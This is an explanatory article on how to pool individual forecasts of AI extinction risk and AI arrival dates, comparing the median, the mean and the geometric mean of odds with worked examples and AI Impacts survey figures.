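# How to combine individual AI risk forecasts: median, mean or geometric mean of odds

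## What each method does to the same set of forecasts

Forecast aggregation combines several people's forecasts into one, called the aggregate or pooled forecast. Many researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and their estimates range from almost zero to almost one. Three common ways to combine such estimates are the median, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. Applied to the same answers about AI risk, these methods can give results that differ several-fold.

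A single figure can help someone who has to act on the forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, imagine a meteorologist whose weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, and a governor who wants one number to decide whether to evacuate the city. A combined forecast can ideally also summarize the current state of expert opinion, as Clemen and Winkler (1999) write in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*.

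Published aggregates for AI come mainly from two projects. The research group AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023, surveying researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how subject specialists in the tournament debated threats to humanity with "superforecasters", people with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions.

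### Odds and log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 1:9. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit.

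Odds are useful because the probability scale squeezes small risks together. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point, but their odds differ by a factor of about ten (1:99 against 1:999). Log odds can also be understood in terms of evidence, as Eric Neyman explains in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't multiplies the odds by ten, whatever they were before. It raises a forecast of 0.1% to about 1%, and a forecast of 50% to about 91%. The second shift is much larger in percentage points, but each adds 2.3 to the log odds.

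Suppose now that five people estimate the risk of extinction from AI, and that their answers are these:

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1:999 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1:99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1:19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1:9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 0 |

### The three formulas

The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest. With five forecasts it is the third, here 5%. With an even number, the usual convention is to take the value halfway between the middle two.

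The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number, a method that also goes by the name of linear pooling:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the five forecasts the sum is 66.1%, and a fifth of that is 13.2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps. Turn each probability into odds, multiply the n odds together and take the nth root, then turn the result back into a probability:

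pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The odds in the example all have the form "1 to something", so we only need to multiply the second numbers. The product 999 × 99 × 19 × 9 × 1 is about 16.9 million, and its fifth root is 27.9. The pooled odds are therefore 1:27.9, and the pooled probability is 1 / 28.9, or 3.5%. Averaging the log odds gives the same result. The last column of the table sums to −16.64, and dividing by five gives −3.33, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5%. Researchers usually call the method logarithmic pooling because it can be calculated from log odds in this way.

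Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the odds gives an answer that depends on whether the question is about extinction or no extinction. The geometric mean of the five extinction probabilities is 3.0%, and that of the five probabilities of no extinction (99.9%, 99%, 95%, 90% and 50%) is 84.2%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 87.2%. Rescaling them to sum to 100% turns the 3.0% into 3.5%, the same result as the geometric mean of odds.

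A headline could therefore report the same five people's forecasts as a 3.5%, 5% or 13.2% risk without making an arithmetic error.

### Changing one answer at a time

The behaviour of each method is easiest to see by altering a single forecast and leaving the other four alone.

| Change to the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
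| 50% becomes 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |
| 50% becomes 99.9999% | 5% | 23.2% | 36.2% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers. In the original five, the 50% answer contributes 10 of the mean's 13.2 percentage points, and raising it to 90% would add eight more. Lowering a low answer barely changes the mean. If the most sceptical person goes from one in a thousand to one in a million, it falls by 0.02 percentage points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, makes the same observation with two forecasters. If one says 10% and the other says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

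The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends of the scale because it responds to ratios. Dividing one person's odds by a thousand divides the pooled odds of five people by the fifth root of a thousand, about four, which is why 3.5% became 0.9%. The last row of the table shows the effect of a very high answer. Raising one forecast from 90% to 99.9999% increases the mean only slightly, but it takes that person's odds from 9:1 to nearly a million to one and brings the geometric mean of odds to 36.2%, well above the mean. The method can therefore give high or low numbers, depending on which answers are most extreme. For questions about extinction, those are often the low ones.

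The median stays at 5% in every row. For the outer answers, it matters only which side of the middle they fall on, so the person who said 50% could say anything from 5% upwards without moving the median. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, the text of a university course on forecasting, point out that no single forecaster or small group can shift the median far, and that it is the same on a linear scale as on a logarithmic one. However, it uses the data less efficiently, since only the middle values count. It can also be the most sensitive of the three methods when the middle answer changes. If the person who said 5% says 9% instead, the median rises by four percentage points, the mean by 0.8 and the geometric mean of odds by 0.4.

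With more forecasters, each answer has less effect on the result under all three methods. In a group of a thousand, one forecaster's shift from one in a thousand to one in a million would lower the pooled odds by less than 1%. There is one exception, which applies however large the group is.

### Answers of exactly zero

If the most sceptical of the five answers 0%, the median is still 5% and the mean is still 13.2%, but the geometric mean of odds is 0%. An answer of 0% means odds of zero, which make the whole product zero however many other people there are and whatever they answer. Similarly, an answer of 100% forces the aggregate to 100%. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the method gives no result. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "veto effect" for this ability of one member to rule out an outcome alone, which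 exists under logarithmic pooling but not under linear pooling.

Taken literally, a forecast of 0% means that no evidence could ever change the forecaster's mind. Few people who enter zero in a survey can mean that. Many probably mean "too small to bother with", and the survey doesn't record whether that was one in ten thousand or one in a billion. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* avoids the problem by defining logarithmic pooling only for forecasts that give every outcome a probability above zero. An analyst with real survey data has to handle the answers that break this rule, usually in one of two ways.

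The first is to drop the zeros. In the example that leaves 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, whose geometric mean of odds is 8.1%. The aggregate was 3.5% when the sceptic said 0.1%, so it more than doubles when the sceptic lowers their forecast to zero. Dropping zeros removes only the lowest forecasts, so the aggregate rises, and it rises more when more zeros are dropped.

The second repair is winsorizing, which keeps everyone in but replaces any forecast beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. (The name comes from the biostatistician Charles P. Winsor.) Statisticians often set the limits at percentiles of the data, for example by moving everything below the 5th percentile up to the 5th percentile. For the present problem that may not help: if more than one answer in twenty is zero, the 5th percentile is zero too. A fixed limit always works, but then the analyst has to pick it, and the aggregate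 depends on the choice. Here is what happens to the five forecasts when the lowest answer is 0% and the analyst applies limits at both ends of the scale:

| Limits | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% and 90% | 14.7% |
| 1% and 99% | 5.4% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.01% and 99.99% | 2.2% |
| 0.0001% and 99.9999% | 0.9% |

Adamczewski objects to winsorizing because the choice of limit is highly subjective and has a massive effect on the results. He finds the technique useful for exploring how much the extreme answers matter, but not suitable for a headline figure. The size of the effect depends on the share of answers that are zero. Once the limit is below every nonzero answer, making it ten times smaller divides the pooled odds by ten to the power of that share. Each tenfold reduction therefore cuts the pooled odds by more than a third if one answer in five is zero, and by about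 a tenth if one in twenty is. The smaller cut is minor compared with the gap between the methods.

Winsorizing also works for the ordinary mean, as does trimming, which discards the same number of forecasts from the top and the bottom. Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, tried both and found them slightly more accurate than the plain mean on the data they considered. Trimming also removes a lone zero without the upward bias of dropping only zeros. Most of the disagreement between the methods came from the lowest and highest of the five forecasts. Without those two, the median is 5%, the mean 5.3% and the geometric mean of odds 3.7%.

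### Why the choice matters for AI risk

On many questions the three methods give similar answers. If the five people had answered 20%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 80%, the median would be 45%, the mean 47% and the geometric mean of odds 46.8%. Between 10% and 90%, a graph of log odds against probability is close to a straight line, so averaging probabilities gives nearly the same answer as averaging log odds. Outside that range the graph bends sharply. A change of one percentage point changes the log odds by 0.04 near 50% and by about 1 near 1%.

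In simulations with groups of ten forecasts, the mean and the geometric mean of odds typically differ by 0 to 3 percentage points when the individual forecasts lie mostly between 10% and 90%, and by up to 18 points when they range from 0.7% to 99.2%. The median can differ more from the other two when the forecasts are lopsided. For the three hurricane models, the median is 25%, the mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 30.7%. The largest of these results is still only 1.4 times the smallest, compared with almost four times in the five-forecaster example.

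Forecasts of AI risk include probabilities near 0% and near 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures that range from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their odds differ by a factor of about ten million. In surveys, many answers are near the bottom of the scale, and a minority are spread far above them. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

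An adapted version of the same question produced no such gap at a public event at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The audience was largely self-selected and far more worried than the researchers. Because the typical answer was close to the middle of the scale, the high and low answers roughly cancelled out, and the mean stayed near the median.

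## Choosing a method: the arguments and the scores on settled questions

An analyst can defend a pooling method by its logical properties or by its accuracy on settled questions. The logical arguments conflict. The accuracy tests favour the geometric mean of odds, but by small margins and on questions unlike human extinction.

### The case for the geometric mean of odds

Jaime Sevilla's *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021) recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, partly because it keeps the information in very low forecasts, which the mean largely ignores. If a reliable insider says one in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, the aggregate ought to fall, because the lower figure requires much stronger evidence.

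His other main reason is that the method is "externally Bayesian". Suppose new evidence arrives and all the forecasters agree on how strong it is. The analyst can pool the old forecasts and then update the aggregate, or let each forecaster update and then pool the new forecasts. Under an externally Bayesian method the order makes no difference. Here are both orders for forecasts of 10% and 50%, with evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't:

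| Order | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 25%, then 50% | 30%, then 56% |
| Update (to 25% and 75%), then pool | 50% | 50% |

On yes-or-no questions, the geometric mean of odds and the median of an odd number of forecasts both make a group behave like a single Bayesian. The median does so because new evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Sevilla's claim that only the geometric mean of odds has this property is therefore too strong. The property is an argument against the mean, but it doesn't help in choosing between the median and the geometric mean of odds.

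Sevilla makes two main exceptions. The first is for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, where he recommends the mean. For example, one forecast might assume that human-level AI will come from today's kind of neural network, and another that it will come from simulated brains. If an analyst gives the first assumption an 80% chance and the second 20%, and the models put the probability of human-level AI by some date at 50% and 5%, the rules of probability give a weighted mean of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. The second exception is for data with badly calibrated outliers. Sevilla would remove them and take the geometric mean of odds, or use the median if he couldn't remove them. He warns against trying exceptions until one gives a result you like.

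### Scoring rules and their matching methods

Researchers measure the accuracy of probability forecasts with scoring rules. Two are standard, and for both, in the form used here, lower is better:

- The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.
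- The log score, or log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 10% scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't.

Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. They differ in how they treat extreme forecasts. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% gets almost the same Brier score as one who gave it 1%, but a log score that is worse by 2.3.

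Neyman and Roughgarden proved that each proper scoring rule has a matching pooling method. The method starts with the difference between each forecast's score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't. The pooled forecast is the probability whose difference equals the average of these differences. Under the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, so the matching method is the mean of the probabilities. Under the log score the difference is minus the log odds, so the matching method is the geometric mean of odds.

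The matching method gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking one forecaster at random and copying their forecast. Neyman illustrates this with two experts, who say 10% and 50%:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert (average score) | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 30% (mean) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
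| 25% (geometric mean of odds) | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 0.29 |

The mean, 30%, beats the average Brier score of a randomly chosen expert by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The geometric mean of odds, 25%, beats the expert's average log score by about 0.11 in either case. However, the 25% forecast has a worse Brier score than the expert's average if the event happens, and the 30% forecast guarantees a log score improvement of only 0.04.

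The theorem compares each method with a randomly chosen expert in the worst case and assumes nothing about how often the experts are right, so it does not show which method will be more accurate in practice. Neyman expects the geometric mean of odds to do better under both scores. He concludes that the same judgement should guide the choice of score and the choice of method. People who think the difference between 1% and 0.01% is important have a reason to use the log score and the geometric mean of odds, while people who would round both to zero might as well use the Brier score and the mean.

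### Objections from defenders of the mean

Alex Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues that the geometric mean of odds breaks a basic rule of probability. Suppose that exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Every event then has odds of 1:1, 1:3 and 1:3, which pool to 32.5%. The three aggregates add up to 97.5%, although one of the events is certain to happen. The mean gives each event exactly one third. (The median does worse than either, with 25% for each event and a total of 75%.)

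An analyst can fix this by rescaling the three results to add up to 100%. Mennen replies that the probability of A then depends on which other questions the analyst asked. It is 32.5% if the experts forecast only A and 33.3% if they also forecast B and C, even though nobody has learned anything new about A.

He also describes a case where the mean is exactly right. One expert has taken all the available information into account, the others add nothing, and you have no idea which expert is the informed one. Each forecast is then equally likely to be the correct one, so the overall probability is their average.

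This situation also explains why the mean fails the test of external Bayesianity. If only one expert is right, new evidence should change how much you trust each of them, but the test keeps their weights fixed. In the example with forecasts of 10% and 50%, the evidence was more likely if the 50% expert was right, by a ratio of 5 to 3. The weights should shift from equal to 62.5% for that expert and 37.5% for the other. With these weights, the mean of their updated forecasts, 75% and 25% respectively, is 56%, the same as if you pool first and then update.

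Mennen also disputes the argument about extreme forecasts. Suppose two experts predict the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every possible sequence the same probability, about one in a million, and the other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims remarkable knowledge, although the first expert's probability is far more extreme. For that sequence, the mean of their forecasts is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.03%. An extreme probability indicates strong evidence only if it is far from the probability a person with no evidence would start with. People disagree about what that starting probability is for human extinction.

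A reader of Mennen's essay answered with a simulation in which the geometric mean of odds does better. The forecasters all watch the same stream of evidence, but each stops at a random moment. Those who watched longer tend to have more extreme forecasts, so giving extreme forecasts more influence also gives the better informed more influence. Mennen accepted the example after some discussion.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that the best method can depend on the decision. Suppose you can take 10 for certain or gamble on winning 500, and two experts put the chance of winning at 10% and 0.1%. The mean is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25 on average, so you should take it, but the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, which makes it worth only about 5. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, the geometric mean of odds favors the certain 10 even when the prize is 500,000.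 Ord finds this absurd when one expert still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning.

Ord's next example favours lower risk estimates. Two experts put an institution's annual risk of collapse at 10% and 0.1%, and we want to know how long it will last. The mean of the risks implies 20 years and the geometric mean of odds about 96. He thinks it is better still to average the expected lifespans under the two forecasts, 10 years and 1,000 years. That gives 505 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of 0.2%, lower than either aggregate.

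Sevilla replied that the gambling example is convincing if the experts reason from radically different assumptions, a case in which he already favored the mean. For experts who have already weighed the different views, he still preferred the geometric mean of odds, though with less confidence than before. He also argued that an analyst should settle on one best-guess probability and use it for every decision. Forecasts of AI extinction fit both of Sevilla's cases to some extent. Much of the disagreement is about basic assumptions, but a thoughtful respondent who says 5% has probably already averaged over several of them.

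Ord's last example shows that no formula can be right in general. A dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and deals one each to A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and privately estimate the probability that C will win. If both say 50%, neither has the king, so C must have it and the correct answer is 100%. The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds are all 50%. To get the right answer, you need to know how the experts' information is related.

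Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) answers that the card game is unusual, because A's and B's information is worth much more together than separately. He considers it reasonable to assume that in most real forecasts each extra forecaster adds less than the one before, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Accuracy on settled questions

In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested their method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, collected by the Good Judgment Project, a large research programme on forecasting. The method, which averages the log odds and then makes the result more extreme, beat several widely used alternatives. The ordinary geometric mean of odds also had better Brier scores than the mean and the median, according to Sevilla's summary of the study.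 David Seaver (1978) found little difference between the mean and the geometric mean of odds in an older experiment, where groups of four people answered general knowledge questions. Sevilla suspects this is because the forecasts were in a range where the two methods give nearly the same result.

A forecaster who writes as Simon M ran a larger test in 2021, using 847 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. A typical question had about 80 forecasters. He scored each method twice, once with all forecasts counting equally and once with more weight on recent ones:

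| Method | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recent weighted more | Log, recent weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The order is the same in every column, including under the Brier score, where the mean has its theoretical guarantee. The gaps are small. Giving the correct outcome 66.4% every time would produce a log score of 0.409, and giving it 64.5% would produce 0.438. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily made a bigger difference than the choice of method, since the mean with that weighting beat the geometric mean of odds with equal weights. When Sevilla repeated the comparison on 899 questions, his log scores were within 0.001 of these. Always forecasting 36%, the share of those questions that resolved "yes", would have scored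 0.652, so all three methods did far better than that baseline.

These results are the best reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds on ordinary questions, but they are weaker evidence for using it on questions about extinction. Simon M's data contained no forecasts below 1% or above 99%, and answers below 1% are largely why the methods disagree about AI risk. More than a third of the events happened, so the questions were not about rare disasters. The forecasters were also volunteers who could update their answers over weeks or months, while survey respondents typically answer once.

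### Extremizing

All three methods give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, but sometimes the right answer is outside that range. Mennen gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and both end up at 25%. All three methods would give 25%. But each expert has found evidence of 3:1 against the event, so together they have 9:1, and the probability should be 10%. If the experts had started at 10% and both risen to 25%, the same reasoning would give 50%.

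Extremizing tries to correct for this by moving the aggregate further from a baseline, which stands for what the forecasters would have said without their separate evidence. On the log odds scale the formula is:

extremized log odds = baseline + d × (pooled log odds − baseline)

A factor d of 1 leaves the aggregate unchanged, and a larger factor moves it further from the baseline. Many researchers use a baseline of 50%, where the log odds are zero, so they multiply the pooled log odds by d.

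*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why aggregates tend to be too cautious. One cause is random error. Someone whose true estimate is 1% can err upwards by many percentage points but downwards by only one, so errors push the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median or, arguably, the geometric mean of odds. The other cause, which affects all three methods, is that forecasters know they are missing information and so sensibly avoid extreme answers. The group has more information than any one member, but the aggregate is still as cautious as the individual forecasts.

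How far to extremize depends on how much information the forecasters share. If they all have the same evidence, the aggregate needs no correction, and if their evidence is entirely separate, it needs a large one. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, derived a compromise that performs as well as possible in the worst case, assuming that extra forecasters bring diminishing returns. For k forecasters the factor is:

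d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The factor is 1.29 for two people and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large groups. However, its derivation is for estimates of numerical quantities, such as economic growth, with a known baseline. Sevilla had the idea of applying it to log odds. Neyman told him that it isn't clear what a baseline means in that setting, and that analysts should ultimately choose the factor from data.

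On the 899 Metaculus questions, the borrowed formula improved the log score of the geometric mean of odds when recent forecasts were weighted more. The score went from 0.370 to 0.351 with a baseline of 50%, and to 0.340 with a baseline of 36%. The second result benefited somewhat from hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that 36% of the questions would resolve "yes". In Simon M's test, a factor of 2.5 was too large and made the log score worse.

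Simon M nevertheless advised against extremizing new Metaculus forecasts. By the site's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% from then until his analysis. A correction that fits the old forecasts could therefore overshoot on new ones. He pointed out that some extremizing factor will always improve past scores unless the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. When he chose the factor using only the previous 100 questions, extremizing made almost no difference over the most recent 200. He also thought extremizing made less sense where forecasters can see each other's answers, because they then share more information.

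For small risks, the baseline is an even bigger problem than the factor. The five forecasts of extinction from the previous section, which ranged from 0.1% to 50%, had a geometric mean of odds of 3.5%. With Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for five people, it becomes:

| Baseline | Extremized aggregate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 19.2% |

Extremizing 3.5% from a baseline of 50% assumes that the forecasters have evidence against extinction, while extremizing it from 1% assumes that they have evidence for it. On Metaculus, an analyst can estimate the baseline from hundreds of settled questions, but there is no record of past human extinctions to estimate it from. One reader of Sevilla's post suggested using the aggregate forecast of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject. For AI risk, that would mean finding people who haven't absorbed the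 experts' arguments. Without a defensible baseline, extremizing can change the result more than the choice between the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds.

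## Combining survey answers: AI Impacts' timelines and extinction-risk figures

Each person's forecast of extinction risk is a single number, while their forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is a curve, because they can give a probability for every future year. Turning the ESPAI timeline answers into one date therefore takes more steps than pooling the extinction answers, and the analyst has to make a choice at each step.

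### How three answers become a curve

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means they can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern feasibility, not adoption. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL.

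The procedure has three steps:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents say in how many years the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the probability that the milestone will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 years for FAOL).
2. The analyst fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero in the year of the survey and rises towards 100%, and two parameters determine its shape. The best fit is the one with the smallest squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's.
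3. For each future year, the analyst takes the mean of all the curves. If three people's curves are at 5%, 30% and 85% in 2040, the aggregate for 2040 is 40%.

The October 2023 aggregate gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the dates are 2037 and 2116. In summer 2022, the 50% dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL. The form of the question also made a large difference. For HLMI, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years reached 50% at 17 years, while those who were given the years and asked for probabilities reached it at 34.

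The second step matters much less than the third, although it looks suspicious. A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points, and Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and ended up with a curve at 99.98%. However, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match all three points exactly, the aggregate hardly changed.

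In the published graphs, the 95% confidence band around each aggregate curve shows only sampling error, or how much the mean might change with a different sample of researchers. It is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion. The band was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people took part, and Grace and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the forecasts had converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

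### Averaging years instead of probabilities

An analyst could also pool the answers in the other direction, by finding the year in which each person reaches 50% and averaging those years. The results for respondents who received fixed probabilities show why this fails:

| Years until | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 5 | 41 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 20 | 1,310 |
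| 90% chance of HLMI | 50 | 457,000 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 70 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 100 | 1,010,000 |

Forecast dates can't be earlier than the present but can be arbitrarily far in the future, so a few huge answers dominate the mean. Some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. About 390 people received the FAOL question in this form, and just three answers of "never" would produce a mean of about 770,000 years. The reported mean of 784,000 years therefore probably reflects the placeholder more than anyone's forecast. If the placeholder had been a billion years, the mean would have been almost ten times as large.

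Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because someone who answers "never" has a curve close to zero for the next few centuries, whichever large number stands for "never". So Grace and colleagues found that the choice of number made little difference to their results.

The median gives the same result in either direction, because a person's curve is at or above 50% in 2070 exactly when that person reaches 50% by 2070. Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience. With an even number of people, the two results can differ slightly, depending on how the analyst splits the middle pair.

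### Why the geometric mean of odds fails here

The previous section's accuracy tests favored the geometric mean of odds, but Adamczewski could not apply it to these curves. In nearly every year, many of them are so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly those values. One such curve then overrides all the others, just as a survey answer of exactly 0% or 100% would.

Rounding makes this worse. Computers store numbers near zero much more precisely than numbers near one, so they can store a probability of one in a billion billion but round its complement to exactly 1. Extremely confident forecasts of "yes" are therefore treated as certain, while equally confident forecasts of "no" are not. Better programming could fix the rounding, but many respondents also entered 0% or 100%. When asked for the chance of FAOL within ten years, at least half answered 0%.

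Winsorizing makes it possible to calculate the geometric mean of odds. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the result is roughly the same curve as the published mean. Adamczewski considers these limits quite extreme. Half of the respondents had to name the years in which they would give a 10% and a 90% chance, so it would be odd to treat those probabilities as too extreme to trust. The comparison suggests how much the mean discounts confident answers, but it doesn't show whether those answers deserve more weight.

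### What the median does to the dates

The respondents who received fixed years gave probabilities directly, so their answers allow a comparison of the mean and the median without any curve fitting:

| Milestone arrives within | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10 years | 10% | 18.3% |
| HLMI, 20 years | 30% | 34.7% |
| HLMI, 40 years | 50% | 54.6% |
| FAOL, 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| FAOL, 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
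| FAOL, 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |

The median is lower than the mean in every row, so it gives later dates. The gap is largest for FAOL, where most people gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. In the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group near 0% and another near 100%. The median is above the mean by 2200. A majority think FAOL is nearly certain by 2500, but a sizeable minority still give lower probabilities, which reduces the mean. If a fifth of the respondents stayed at zero forever, the mean could never rise above 80%.

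Adamczewski's preferred curve uses the median, but it also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight for each question. The table compares it with his reproduction of the original method, which puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110 instead of the published 2116:

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
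| Both merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The shift in the arrival of human-level AI from 2047 to 2073 comes mainly from merging HLMI with a question that has a much later date, rather than from using the median. On each question separately, Adamczewski's method and the original one give very similar 50% dates.

Drawing straight lines between the known points on the two mean curves, then averaging the curves, roughly separates the two effects. This gives a merged mean of about 34% in 2048, 47% in 2073 and 62% in 2103, compared with merged medians of 20%, 50% and 80%. Using the median instead of the mean therefore barely moves the middle of the merged curve but makes the curve much steeper. The steeper curve can look like greater certainty, although the respondents' disagreement is unchanged. The middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

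Adamczewski merged the questions because they describe nearly the same event and because readers tend to pick one. Of the 20 articles he checked that cited the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. He was moderately confident that merging was an improvement. His confidence that the median was better than the mean was "very low", and he called the mean a reasonable option. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that the choice of method matters, but not that the median is the right choice.

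AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of a later survey, the 2024 wave, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts planned to use his code for later waves. A newer date is directly comparable with 2047 or 2116 only if it comes from the same question and pooling method, since a change in either could look like a change of opinion.

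### The extinction-risk figures

For extinction there are no curves to fit. Grace and colleagues asked every respondent about the long-run effects of HLMI, including the chance that they would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also gave each respondent one of several more specific questions, chosen at random, about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Most of the figures below come from the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, and the later journal version states the 2023 share for each specific question:

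| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Extremely bad outcome of HLMI | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | under 50% |
| Extinction or similar, from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | at least 50% |
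| The same, from inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

(The two inexact shares follow from the medians.)

On the specific questions, the mean is two to three times the median, so confusing the two is a serious error. The news site IFLScience made this error when it reported 5% as the "mean prediction" in 2023. The mean on that question was 16.2%.

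The apparent effect of the wording also depends on whether we use the mean or the median. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet the respondents who were asked about losing control gave higher answers. Their median was twice that of the respondents asked the broader question, while their mean was only 1.2 times as high.

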